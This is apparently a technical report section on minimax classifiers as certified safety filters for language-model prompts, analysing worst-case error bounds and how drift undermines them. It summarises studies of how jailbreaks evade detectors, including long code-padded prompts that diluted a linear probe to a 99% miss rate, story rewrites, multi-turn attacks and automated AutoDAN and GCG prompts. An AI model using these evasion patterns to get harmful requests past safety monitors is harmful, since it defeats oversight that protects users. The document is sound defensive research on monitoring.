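For each average that moves beyond its tolerance, the error bound rises by the excess multiplied by the size of that average's weight. In the one-feature example, if the average of yψ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the bound rises from 11% to 11% + (0.3 − 0.02)/2 = 25%. The exact error rate of the randomised rule is also (1 − 0.5)/2 = 25%.

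Mazuelas and colleagues state the theorem for the distribution that produced the training examples, to cover cases where sampling error exceeds the tolerances. The theorem also applies to deployed traffic from a different distribution, because the proof uses the underlying distribution only through its feature averages and does not require τ to have been estimated from it. However, their further result that the original bound holds with, say, 95% probability does not carry over, because its tolerances allow only for sampling error.

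The theorem's bound rises whichever way the averages move. If the average of yψ rose to 0.9, the bound would be 15%, even though the error rate would fall to 5%. An earlier step in the proof keeps the direction of each movement and gives exactly 5%. Both versions require the new averages, which depend on labels, and a developer has labels only for prompts that someone has reviewed.

Small shifts in many feature averages can together raise the bound substantially. If 500 features each have a weight of 0.02 and each average moves 0.05 beyond its tolerance, the bound rises by 50 percentage points. Features with zero weight don't affect the bound, however far their averages move. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2023), in *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions*, trained MRCs on data with thousands of measurements per example. On one dataset with 10,000 measurements,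 the classifier used about 172, so the averages of the rest could change by any amount without affecting its bound.

Adding features can lower the training bound but make it more sensitive to drift. Suppose the developer in the one-feature example also matches the average of ψ², which is 0.7, and sets the tolerances to zero. With yψ alone, the worst traffic has 80% of prompts at perfect scores and 20% at zero, so ψ² averages 0.8. The new feature rules out this traffic, which lowers the bound. But the weight on yψ rises from 0.5 to about 1.14, so the same drift changes the bound more.

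| Matched averages | Bound in training | Bound after yψ falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| yψ | 10% | 25% |
| yψ and ψ² | 4.3% | 38.6% |

The average of ψ² stays at 0.7 in the last column. The increase is mostly real, since the second filter would err about 36% of the time on some traffic with these averages. A developer who chose the filter with the lower training bound would have the one that can do worse under this drift.

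### Earlier games with fixed inputs

MRCs grew out of work that treats training as a game between a classifier and an imaginary adversary who chooses the distribution. *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) used such a game for problems where some errors are worse than others. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) developed a version for general loss functions, and Fathony and colleagues published another for several classes in the same year.

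In these games the adversary has to keep the training prompts, each with its original frequency. Only the labels can change, and the feature averages limit how much. This restriction replaces the maximum over all prompts in φ with an average over the n training prompts:

$$\min_\mu\ 1-\tau^\top\mu+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(\mu,x_i)+\lambda^\top|\mu|$$

Here φ(μ, xᵢ) is the same expression as before for a single prompt. Since τ is also an average over the training examples, everything except the penalty is now an average of per-example losses. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (2018) proves that, for other measures of loss, one constrained game similarly reduces to an average of many small unconstrained games.

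For two labels, Farnia and Tse write the loss as max{0, (1 − s)/2, −s}, where s is the classifier's score multiplied by the true label. An SVM minimises a similar loss, max{0, 1 − s}, so solving these games amounts to ordinary training with an unusual loss.

Calling a classifier "minimax" guarantees little by itself. With other losses, Farnia and Tse's construction produces least-squares regression and logistic regression, two of the most common methods in statistics, so a developer who trains a probe by logistic regression is already solving a minimax problem of this kind.

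The one-feature example shows why such a game gives no bound for new prompts. Suppose every training prompt scored either 0.8 or −0.8, always on the correct side. With a tolerance of 0.02, the adversary can flip at most 1.25% of the labels, so the game's worst-case error is 1.25%. Now suppose yψ is 1 for 90% of new prompts and −1 for the other 10%. The average of yψ is still 0.8, but the filter errs on 10% of prompts. The game excludes this traffic because no training prompt scored 1 or −1.

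Farnia and Tse prove a bound on how well their method generalises to new examples from the same source as the training data, so the bound doesn't cover distribution shift.

MRCs avoid this problem in theory, but the usual implementation partly reintroduces it. Computing φ requires a maximum over every possible prompt, but in most of their experiments Mazuelas and colleagues take it over only the training prompts. On the data above, that also gives a bound of 1.25%, even though the resulting filter would err 12.2% of the time on some traffic in the full uncertainty set.

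They prove that the shortcut becomes accurate with enough training prompts, but the proof assumes that the training prompts and new prompts come from the same distribution. The guarantee is also weak, since with one feature and 100,000 prompts the theorem adds about 56 percentage points to the bound. The approximation converged much faster than the theorem guarantees in their experiments, but these also had no distribution shift.

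A developer who wants the bound to cover new kinds of prompts should therefore compute φ over every value the features can take. This is easy for one bounded score but hard for hundreds of activation coordinates that depend on one another. An easier, partial remedy is to check each incoming prompt, which can be done without labels. If the lower limits on the prompt's label probabilities add up to more than 1, the calculation did not cover that prompt, and the system can escalate it.

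### What the experiments measured

In 2020, Mazuelas and colleagues tested MRCs with features that record whether a measurement is below some threshold. The table shows five of their six datasets, with the error rate of always guessing the larger class added for comparison.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Test error | Upper bound | Always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic | 16% | 18% | 21% | 46% |
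| Credit | 12% | 15% | 17% | 44% |
| Diabetes | 22% | 26% | 28% | 35% |
| Liver | 28% | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| Haberman | 24% | 27% | 27% | 26% |

The MRC's bounds are much closer to its test errors than the MPM's were. On the diabetes records, the linear MPM had almost the same test error as the MRC but a bound of 68.8%. Part of the difference is that the MRC bounds the overall error and includes the class shares in the averages it matches, so guessing the larger class is always an option.

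That option explains the last two rows. The MRC did no better than guessing on the liver and Haberman data, and its tight bound is little evidence of whether it can tell the classes apart. Harmful prompts are far rarer than the smaller class in either dataset, so a low overall bound for a safety filter could be even less informative.

These upper bounds are also not guaranteed at any useful confidence level, because the tolerances were about an eighth as wide as the paper's theorem requires for 95% confidence. In most of the later experiments by Mazuelas and colleagues, the tolerances were 0.3 standard errors, and a sample average falls that close to the true average only about a quarter of the time. With hundreds of features, the set almost certainly excludes the distribution that produced the data.

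Tolerances wide enough to be safe for any distribution are usually much wider than the actual sampling errors, and training with them can produce a worse classifier. Mazuelas and colleagues suggest training with narrow tolerances and then certifying the classifier with wide ones. In the simplest version, the developer multiplies each feature's extra width by the size of its weight, sums these products, and adds the sum to the bound.

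Their main comparison covers ten datasets, each split randomly into training and test data 20 times. The average error rate was 19.7% for the randomised MRC, 17.4% for the deterministic version and 17.1% for an SVM tuned by cross-validation. The deterministic version was within one percentage point of the SVM on every dataset. Its bounds were looser, typically about 10 points from its error rate, compared with about 5 for the randomised version.

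When examples are scarce, the bound can be too low even without shift. Bondugula and colleagues used tolerances of one standard error on 13 datasets with thousands of measurements per example. On four of them, the bound was below the error rate estimated by cross-validation. The gap was largest on a dataset with 50 examples and 4,434 measurements per example, where the bound was 18% and the estimated error was 38%, though that estimate is very uncertain. A safety team with a few dozen examples of a new attack and thousands of activation coordinates would be in a similar position.

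### Training on larger datasets

Developers usually train large classifiers by adjusting the weights after each small random batch of examples. This works because the average loss on a batch approximates the average on the full dataset. But the MRC objective contains a maximum over prompts, and a small batch will usually miss the prompt that determines that maximum.

*Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025) avoids this by rewriting the problem as a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. With two labels there are three constraints per training prompt, but only a few of them affect the solution. The algorithm solves a small version of the problem, finds the constraints its solution violates most and the omitted features that matter most, adds at most 400 of each, and repeats.

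On two-class datasets, the new algorithm was around ten times faster than earlier MRC methods when there were many examples, and around twice as fast when there were also many features. The table gives its results.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Training time | Test error | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats vs dogs | 23,262 | 512 | 29 seconds | 1% | 21% |
| Yearbook | 37,921 | 512 | 38 seconds | 11% | 31% |
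| rcv1 | 20,242 | 47,236 | 2.3 hours | 4% | 19% |
| real_sim | 72,309 | 20,958 | 5.3 hours | 13% | 20% |
| news20 | 19,996 | 1,355,191 | 39 hours | 4% | 17% |

The earlier MRC methods could not finish news20 within the limits on time and memory. MRCs can still be slow compared with ordinary classifiers, and on rcv1 a fast SVM method needed only about four minutes. But training an MRC on a few hundred activation coordinates and tens of thousands of labelled prompts should be computationally feasible.

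If the algorithm stops before it has satisfied every constraint, the reported bound may be slightly too low. The settings in these experiments allowed it to be up to one percentage point too low. Where Bondugula and colleagues could compute the exact answer, the difference was at most 0.2 points on average. A difference of 0.2 points is still four times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production filter flags, so a safety team would need stricter settings.

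The cats-and-dogs task is the closest of these to a probe, because its features come from the internal layers of an existing neural network. The classifier was wrong on about 1% of test images, and its error bound was 21%. That bound applies to the randomised rule. Bondugula and colleagues describe a classifier that always picks the highest-scoring label, for which the general guarantee is only that the error stays below 42%.

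## How strong the bounds are at the error rates a safety filter needs

An MPM can guarantee a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flags, only if its boundary lies about 45 standard deviations from the benign mean. If benign scores were normally distributed, 3.3 would be enough.

### The separation each guarantee needs

Setting the bound 1/(1 + κ²) equal to an error limit ε gives the required separation, κ = √((1 − ε)/ε). The table compares this with the separations that are enough when the developer knows something about the shape of the score distribution.

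| Error limit | Any shape | Symmetric | Single peak | Symmetric, single peak | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.05% | 44.7 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 21.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 70.7 | 66.7 | 47.1 | 3.7 |

The worst-case bound shrinks only as about 1/κ², so making it ten times smaller takes about 3.2 times the separation κ. A Gaussian tail shrinks roughly as exp(−κ²/2), so each further factor of ten takes less than one extra standard deviation. If a filter's benign scores are Gaussian and it flags 0.05% of them, its separation is about 3.3 and the MPM bound on its false positive rate is 8.5%, about 170 times the true rate.

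At a separation of about 10, the worst case puts 1% of the class at the boundary and the other 99% at a single point, a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean on the side away from the boundary. The 1% then accounts for 99% of the variance. Real traffic could match this only if nearly all prompts in the class started to get the same score just as the outliers appeared. That is implausible, but even if the bulk of the class kept half of the original variance, the outliers could still make up about 0.5% of the class.

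None of the five datasets in the 2001 paper by Lanckriet and colleagues came near a separation of 10. The lowest bound, 7.3% for breast cancer with a Gaussian kernel, corresponds to a separation of 3.6. Adding measurements can increase the separation. If the measurements were independent and each put the class means one standard deviation apart, 400 of them would give a separation of 10, and 40,000 would give 100. The coordinates of an activation vector carry overlapping information, so the separation would probably grow more slowly.

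Extra measurements improve the worst-case bound only by raising κ. In *A General Projection Property for Distribution Families*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2009) proved that any distribution of scores with the mean and variance implied by the full vector's means and covariances comes from some distribution of the vector with those means and covariances. A score that combines thousands of coordinates therefore has the same worst case as a score that combines two, if κ is the same.

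### What assumptions about shape buy

Yu and colleagues extended their result to symmetric and single-peaked distributions, and Shen and colleagues used that extension to derive the formulas for the two symmetric columns. Symmetry roughly halves the bound because every outlier on the wrong side of the boundary must be matched by one equally far on the other side of the mean, and both count toward the fixed variance.

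If a distribution has a single peak, its outliers must lie in a tail that thins out steadily from that peak, rather than in a separate clump. In lecture slides, Goulart (2014) gives the one-sided bound for this case as 4/9 of the usual one when κ is above about 1.3. In an example about people's heights, this limits the share beyond a certain height to 6.3%, compared with about 14% using the mean and variance alone.

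These assumptions only multiply the bound by a constant. To make it shrink faster, the developer has to assume something about the tail. *Tight Bounds for the Expected Risk of Linear Classifiers*, by Honorio and Jaakkola, derives a tight bound that falls exponentially for sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails shrink at least as fast as those of some bell curve. If that bell curve has the same standard deviation as the class, then by the textbook formula exp(−κ²/2), a 0.01% limit requires a separation κ of 4.3.

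The developer could also match more moments. For a bell curve, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is three times the squared variance. If the developer knows that a class has this fourth moment, at most 3/κ⁴ of the class can lie κ or more standard deviations from the mean, and a separation of 13 guarantees an error rate of 0.01%. Huang and colleagues suggest using higher moments such as skewness, but cite a proof that finding the tightest bound from them is computationally intractable in general. The calculation is easy for a single score with fixed weights, but a few outliers can dominate an estimated fourth moment, even more than they dominate an estimated variance.

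Any such assumption has to hold for future traffic as well as for the training data. Symmetry and a single peak are least reliable under new jailbreaks, which are what the developer most wants the guarantee to cover. A jailbreak that moves a minority of harmful prompts towards the boundary can create a second peak and make the distribution lopsided.

### Moments estimated from a sample

The bounds so far require exact means and covariances. The 2002 paper by Lanckriet and colleagues shows how to allow for errors in them. The true mean may lie up to ν standard deviations from its estimate in any direction. The true covariance matrix may differ from its estimate by up to ρ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

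Training then changes in two ways. The developer adds ρ to the variance of every measurement before computing the separation, which gives a smaller value κ_ρ, and then subtracts ν:

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \le \frac{1}{1+(\kappa_\rho-\nu)^2}$$

In the running example with two measurements, the exact moments gave a bound of 16.7%. With 50 Gaussian examples per class, typical sampling errors are about ν = 0.2 and ρ = 0.92, and allowing for them raises the bound to 31%. With 5,000 examples per class, the bound is 18%. To cover the true moments 95% of the time, the allowance would have to be larger than these typical errors.

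Huang and colleagues found that the predicted error limit can be too low without an allowance. They trained an MPM on moments estimated from ten examples of each of two Gaussian classes. Under a Gaussian assumption, its predicted limit was 0.9%, but it got 7.0% of the test points wrong. They then set ν and ρ from the true moments, which they knew because they had generated the data. The limit rose to 12.7% and the test error fell to 2.0%. The allowance improved both the classifier and the guarantee, but a developer wouldn't know the true moments and would have to guess the size of the allowance.

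The moment-only bound for the original classifier would have been about 15%, more than twice the 7.0% test error. So when there are only two measurements, the worst-case bound can be loose enough to hold despite some estimation error.

In *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017) set the allowance using high-probability bounds on the difference between the estimated and true moments. Their method then finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case error at that confidence level. Each class's allowance is proportional to its own uncertainty, which suits a safety filter with few harmful examples and many benign ones. They found that the method can produce better classifiers when data is limited.

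Kim, Magnani and Boyd found the same pattern with linear discriminant analysis in *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*. They resampled the training set 100 times to estimate the size of the allowance. On sonar and ionosphere data, the robust version was substantially more accurate when the training set was small, but the advantage disappeared as the set grew.

However, no sample can put an upper limit on the variance of a completely arbitrary distribution. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 scores 1,000 standard deviations from the rest. These rare prompts multiply the variance by 11, yet a sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The MPM makes no assumption about the distribution's shape once the moments are known, but a high-probability guarantee on moments estimated from a sample needs one, such as a cap on how large the measurements can get.

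### Activations with thousands of coordinates

The activation vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open language model, have 4,096 coordinates, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the two classes together have no more training examples than coordinates, there is a direction along which the examples within each class do not vary, and the class means will almost always differ along it. Training an MPM without an allowance would then give an infinite separation and a computed worst-case error of 0%.

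The problem remains with somewhat more examples. Suppose each example consists of 1,000 measurements of pure Gaussian noise, and 600 examples are labelled harmful and 600 benign. The classes are identical, so no filter can do better than a coin toss. But by chance, some weighted sum of the measurements will typically separate the two samples by about 2.25 standard deviations or more, and the MPM's bound on the error rate would be 16.5% or lower.

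The 2002 allowance prevents this but can be very large in high dimensions, because ρ adds up the errors in all the entries. With 10,000 examples and 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, ρ is typically about 41. Adding it to every variance divides the separation by 6.5.

The derivation needs only a weaker limit, on the largest error in the variance along any single direction (the operator norm of the error). In the same example, this norm is about 1.7, and the separation falls by a factor of 1.6.

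*High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) derives how small the operator-norm error of a covariance estimate can be for Gaussian data. This minimum depends on the effective rank, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates divided by the largest variance in any direction. The sample covariance's error is within a constant factor of the minimum. As a fraction of the largest variance, that error is roughly the square root of the ratio of the effective rank to the number of examples.

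Even if a few directions account for most of the variance in activations, the error can be large compared with the variance in the directions a filter uses, because each class tends to vary little in those directions. Suppose the largest variance is 100, the effective rank is 40 and there are 10,000 examples. The error is then around 6, which is small compared with 100 but large compared with a variance of 1 in the direction the filter uses. Allowing for this error would divide the separation by about 2.7.

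A developer can avoid most of this by training the filter first and certifying it afterwards on fresh examples. Once the weights are fixed, the developer only has to estimate the mean and variance of the scores for each class, however many coordinates the activations have. The same examples would give a direct estimate of the error rate, which would usually be much lower than the bound. Unlike that estimate, the bound also covers other traffic whose scores have the same mean and variance.

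### When harmful prompts are rare

Because an MRC bounds the error over all traffic, its bound can be both very low and useless when harmful prompts are rare.

In the one-feature MRC, where yψ is the true label times an existing classifier's score, the bound with no tolerance is (1 − average of yψ)/2. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and the existing classifier gives every prompt a score of −1, meaning clearly benign. Then yψ is 1 for the benign 99% and −1 for the harmful 1%, so it averages 0.98 and the bound is 1%. The filter never flags anything, so its actual error rate is also 1%, but it misses every harmful prompt.

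A much better filter could have a slightly higher overall error rate. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of benign prompts errs on 1.09% of traffic.

In general, a bound on the overall error rate limits the false negative rate only to that bound divided by the base rate of harmful prompts. If 10 in every 100,000 prompts are harmful, guaranteeing that a filter misses at most 10% of them requires an overall bound of 0.001%. The sampling formula that gave 18,400 labelled prompts for a tolerance of 0.02 gives about 18 billion here, just to make the tolerance small enough. Sharper formulas for averages near their maximum require far fewer, but even a direct test would take about 300,000 labelled prompts with no errors.

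The remedy is to bound each class separately, as the MPM does. If ψ averages 0.7 over harmful prompts and −0.98 over benign ones, the randomised filter misses 15% of the harmful prompts and flags 1% of the benign ones, whatever the base rate. A developer can also train the MRC with each class given half the weight. An overall bound of 5% then limits the sum of the two error rates to 10%. Either way, the developer needs enough harmful prompts. By the same formula, a tolerance of 0.02 on the harmful-class average requires about 18,400 of them, which a team is unlikely to have for a new kind of attack.

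### Certificates for three harmful-text classifiers

*Beyond Red-Teaming*, by Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), is the nearest published work to a certificate of this kind for a language-model safety filter. They trained three classifiers, none of them an MPM or an MRC, to detect harmful text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the entries in the final activation vector and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. They fitted regions to the activations of 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, and calculated whether each classifier would flag every point inside those regions.

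The first kind of region was a box whose sides align with the main directions in which the activations vary. The lowest score in a box is always at a corner, found by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the score. Kezins and colleagues tried a single box around all the activations and sets of smaller boxes around clusters. Every configuration contained points that the classifier would let through, for all three classifiers and both thresholds they tested.

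That result was close to inevitable, because no box that contains a missed prompt can pass, and the classifiers had missed some of the 10,000 prompts themselves. Scores went as low as 0.070 for BERT (main threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (0.80). Kezins and colleagues correctly cite these prompts as evidence that the failures are real, but an ordinary test is enough to find them.

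If a box extends four standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent directions and the filter weights them equally, its worst corner is also extreme, at 256 standard deviations from the mean score. An MPM needs only 100 standard deviations between the mean score and the threshold, even for a 0.01% guarantee.

The boxes also left out many harmful prompts. When Kezins and colleagues fitted a single box to 9,900 prompts and checked it against 100 others, the Llama box contained 23% of them and the GPT-2 box 83%. They conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm more widely. The number of dimensions alone could explain much of this gap. In any one direction, a new prompt has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the directions were independent, a new prompt would fall inside the box 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096 dimensions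 and 86% of the time with the 768 of the smallest GPT-2.

The second kind of region was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the harmful activations as one or more overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The scores from each cloud follow a bell curve, and the certified coverage is the share of the modelled prompts that score above the threshold. Each lower threshold in the table is the lowest score of any harmful test prompt, so it catches 100% of those prompts by construction. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same.

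| Classifier | Harmful test prompts caught | Benign test prompts flagged | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 3% | 80% |
| BERT, lower threshold | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2, lower threshold | 100% | 83% | 98% |

The test figures come from only 100 prompts of each kind, but two of the gaps are too large to be due to luck. If Llama caught 80% of such prompts, the chance of all 100 scoring above its threshold would be about one in five billion. Either the test prompts differ from the 10,000 or the bell curves fit the activations poorly. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to use bell curves that ignore correlations between coordinates, because estimating the full covariance matrix takes far more examples than there are coordinates.

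The certificates would be much weaker without the assumption of Gaussian distributions. When a single Gaussian certifies 95% coverage, the threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations below the harmful mean. At that threshold, the mean and variance alone guarantee coverage of only 1.64²/(1 + 1.64²), or about 73%, so the other 22 percentage points come from the assumed shape.

This conversion works directly for the BERT certificate, because its model is a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, and an MPM would start from the same mean and covariances. The other two certificates use three clouds each, so one would need the separation for each cloud. For BERT, coverage of 55% puts the threshold 0.13 standard deviations below the harmful mean, and the moment-only guarantee is that the filter catches at least 1.6% of harmful prompts. At the lower score threshold of 0.13, coverage rounds to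 100%, which implies a separation of at least 2.6 standard deviations and a moment-only guarantee of at least 87%, but the classifier then flagged 59% of benign test prompts. Coverage at this threshold isn't exactly 100%, since the BERT prompt that scored 0.070 falls below it.

These certificates cover only the last step of the classifier. The rest of the language model lies between the prompt and the final activation vector, and the method does not show which prompts, if any, produce a given vector. A failure point in a box may therefore be unreachable, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn such points back into text. A harmful prompt can also land outside the fitted region, where the certificate does not apply. Kezins and colleagues note that kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts, such as help with biological weapons, get no certificate. The certificates also do not limit false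 positives, because the regions describe only harmful prompts.

An MPM trained on activations would have a similar gap. Its uncertainty set would include distributions of activations that no collection of prompts could produce, so the bound would be looser but still valid. The more serious problem is that the means and covariances of past activations don't show how far a user could move the activations by rewording a prompt.

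## What ordinary drift in traffic does to the guarantee

In the running example, harmful prompts have a mean score of 20 and the MPM flags every prompt that scores at least 10. Suppose harmful prompts gradually start to look more innocent, and their mean score falls to 17.8. The guarantee that the filter misses at most 16.7% of them no longer applies, because it was derived for a mean of 20. But the Chebyshev argument works for any mean and variance, so it also gives a bound of about 25% for the changed traffic.

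### The bound after the moments move

Before any drift, the class mean lies κσ from the boundary, where σ is the standard deviation of the class's scores. If the mean then moves a distance m towards the boundary and the standard deviation becomes σ′, the new separation is

$$\kappa' = \frac{\kappa\sigma - m}{\sigma'}$$

and the error rate is at most 1/(1 + κ′²). Once the mean reaches the boundary, the bound is 100%.

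The table applies this to the harmful class, which starts with a separation of √5. The last column gives the miss rate if the scores follow a bell curve before and after the change.

| Change in harmful scores | New separation | Worst-case bound | Miss rate for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| Mean moves half a standard deviation | 1.74 | 24.9% | 4.1% |
| Mean moves one standard deviation | 1.24 | 39.6% | 10.8% |
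| Variance doubles | 1.58 | 28.6% | 5.7% |
| Variance doubles and mean moves half an (old) standard deviation | 1.23 | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| Mean moves 2.24 standard deviations | 0 | 100% | 50% |

In every row but the last, the bell-curve miss rate stays below the original bound of 16.7%. That bound is so loose that a filter's miss rate can increase several times over without exceeding it. But after the drift, the guarantee no longer rules out a distribution with a miss rate above 16.7%.

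The same drift does more damage at the error rates a safety filter needs. If benign scores follow a bell curve and the filter flags 0.05% of them, a shift of half a standard deviation toward the threshold raises the false positive rate to 0.26%, and doubling the variance raises it to 1%. On a million benign prompts, that is 2,600 or 10,000 false alarms instead of 500. The moment bound rises by a smaller factor, from 8.5% to 11.4% or 15.6%.

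Some drift has no effect on the bound. The uncertainty set fixes the mean and covariance of all the measurements, but the bound for a trained filter depends only on the mean and variance of its score, which here is 4z₁ + z₂. If z₁ averages 1 less and z₂ averages 4 more, the harmful mean moves from (4, 4) to (3, 8) and leaves the set. The mean score is still 20, so the bound still holds if the variance of the scores hasn't grown.

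The guarantee also holds when the distribution of scores changes shape but keeps the same mean and variance. The miss rate can still rise sharply. If harmful scores changed from a bell curve to the two-point pattern described earlier, the miss rate would rise from 1.3% to almost 16.7%, or about thirteen times as many missed attacks.

For an MRC, Theorem 7 plays the same role, adding each average's excess movement multiplied by the size of its weight.

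### What researchers have tested instead

As of early December 2026, a renewed search found no published test of an MPM or an MRC as a language-model safety filter, though some work comes close. Kezins and colleagues certify regions of activations instead of moments. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) studies language models that judge whether to block a query, and its intended limit on missed attacks assumes that all examples come independently from one unknown distribution. *DataSentinel* (2025) uses minimax training to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or other data, but its inner maximum is over simulated attacks rather than distributions that share moments.

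The evidence on drift therefore comes from studies of other filters. Most report error rates but not the underlying means and variances, so the claims below about moments are inferences unless described as measured.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from logs of real chatbot conversations. Most of the jailbreaks simulate real use. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where users voted on them. They favoured jailbreaks that were popular or rising quickly, and attached a harmful question to each one they drew.

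When a detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

If the detector's scores for jailbreaks followed a bell curve throughout, the distance from their mean to the decision boundary fell from about 2.9 standard deviations to 1.6. The mean could have moved 1.3 standard deviations towards the boundary, or the standard deviation could have grown by about 80%. Either change would have raised the moment bound on the miss rate from 10.8% to 28.1%. The observed miss rate of 5.5% is below even the lower bound, so a bound computed in the first month might well have held all year. However, that bound would also have allowed 50 times as many misses as the detector had at the start.

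New jailbreak techniques are perhaps more likely than a gradual shift of the whole class, and they can raise the variance while barely moving the mean. Suppose a new jailbreak in the running example makes up 5% of harmful prompts and averages a score of 8, just below the threshold, with the same spread as the others. The overall mean falls only from 20 to 19.4, but the variance rises from 20 to 26.8. The bound rises from 16.7% to 23.3%, mostly because of the variance. If the scores in both groups are bell-shaped, the miss rate rises from 1.3% to 4.6%.

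Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector on its own output, adding its labels for each week's new prompts to the training data as if they were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3%, which matched the result of retraining on human labels. They attribute the success to slow drift, which meant the previous week's detector could still label almost all the new prompts correctly.

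It performed worse with less initial data or a smaller trainable part. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fully trained | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Same, but only one week of initial labels | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Much smaller model, fully trained | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
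| Llama model left unchanged, only a final classifier trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

The classifier in the last row is the closest to a probe, and self-training made it worse overall. With human labels it was the best of the four, so the features still contained the information it needed. Its own labelling errors probably caused the decline.

All of this assumes that attackers aren't trying to get past the detector. People who wrote jailbreaks in 2023 were adapting to the chatbots' own safety training rather than to a detector. Piet and colleagues also left out attacks found by automated search. When they tried two such methods, the self-trained detector caught only 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts.

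### Longer prompts

The move from short prompts to long ones is much more abrupt. On long prompts, the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99.13% of attacks.

A miss rate that high constrains the moments whatever the shape of the distribution. The Chebyshev bound implies that if a share e of a class falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the class mean can be at most √((1 − e)/e) standard deviations on the right side. For a miss rate of 99.13%, that limit is 0.09, so the mean score of the long attacks had either crossed the threshold or come almost level with it.

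This probe averages over the whole prompt, and the long benign prompts in the study average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the long attacks in a similar way, by adding code to short harmful requests, so even a 10,000-token request would be about 1% of such a prompt. If ordinary code scored 0 on average in the running example, the mean score of attacks like these would drop from 20 to about 0.2. Averaging over so many tokens probably also shrinks the variance, which makes matters worse here because the mean is on the wrong side and nearly all the scores would be close to it.

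Kramár and colleagues first tried an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it missed most long attacks. The probe they selected for further work computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They trained both probes on short prompts and a few conversations, then trained another attention probe on long prompts as well.

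| Test set | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Attention probe with long training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 29.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 35.5% |
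| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Benign security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 4.9% |

Both remedies fixed the problem with long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data multiplied the training cost by 22, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The new architecture achieved nearly the same result when trained only on short prompts. Neither remedy helped much against attacks rewritten as stories, and more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks still got through. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

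The selected probe works because adding code around a harmful request doesn't lower the score of the ten tokens that contain it, so the mean of the harmful class should stay roughly where it was. However, the highest score tends to rise with the number of scores, so the benign class can drift towards the boundary when prompts get longer. One variant that took the highest score of any single token caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts.

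The same would be true of an MPM trained on these activations. If its features were averages over the whole prompt, longer prompts would invalidate its bound on false negatives. If they were maxima, longer prompts could invalidate its bound on false positives instead. The choice of features determines which kinds of drift change the moments, and minimax training does not change the features.

### New subjects and formats

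In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) measured how far the averages of yes-or-no features, which an MRC can match, move when the subject changes. One task in the PAN competition was to tell human solutions to problems from AI solutions. All the training problems were mathematical, but 84% of the test problems came from other subjects, mainly business. A phrase that one AI model uses to introduce its final answer appeared in 93.6% of the training solutions and in none of the test solutions. Another marker fell from 99.3% to zero.

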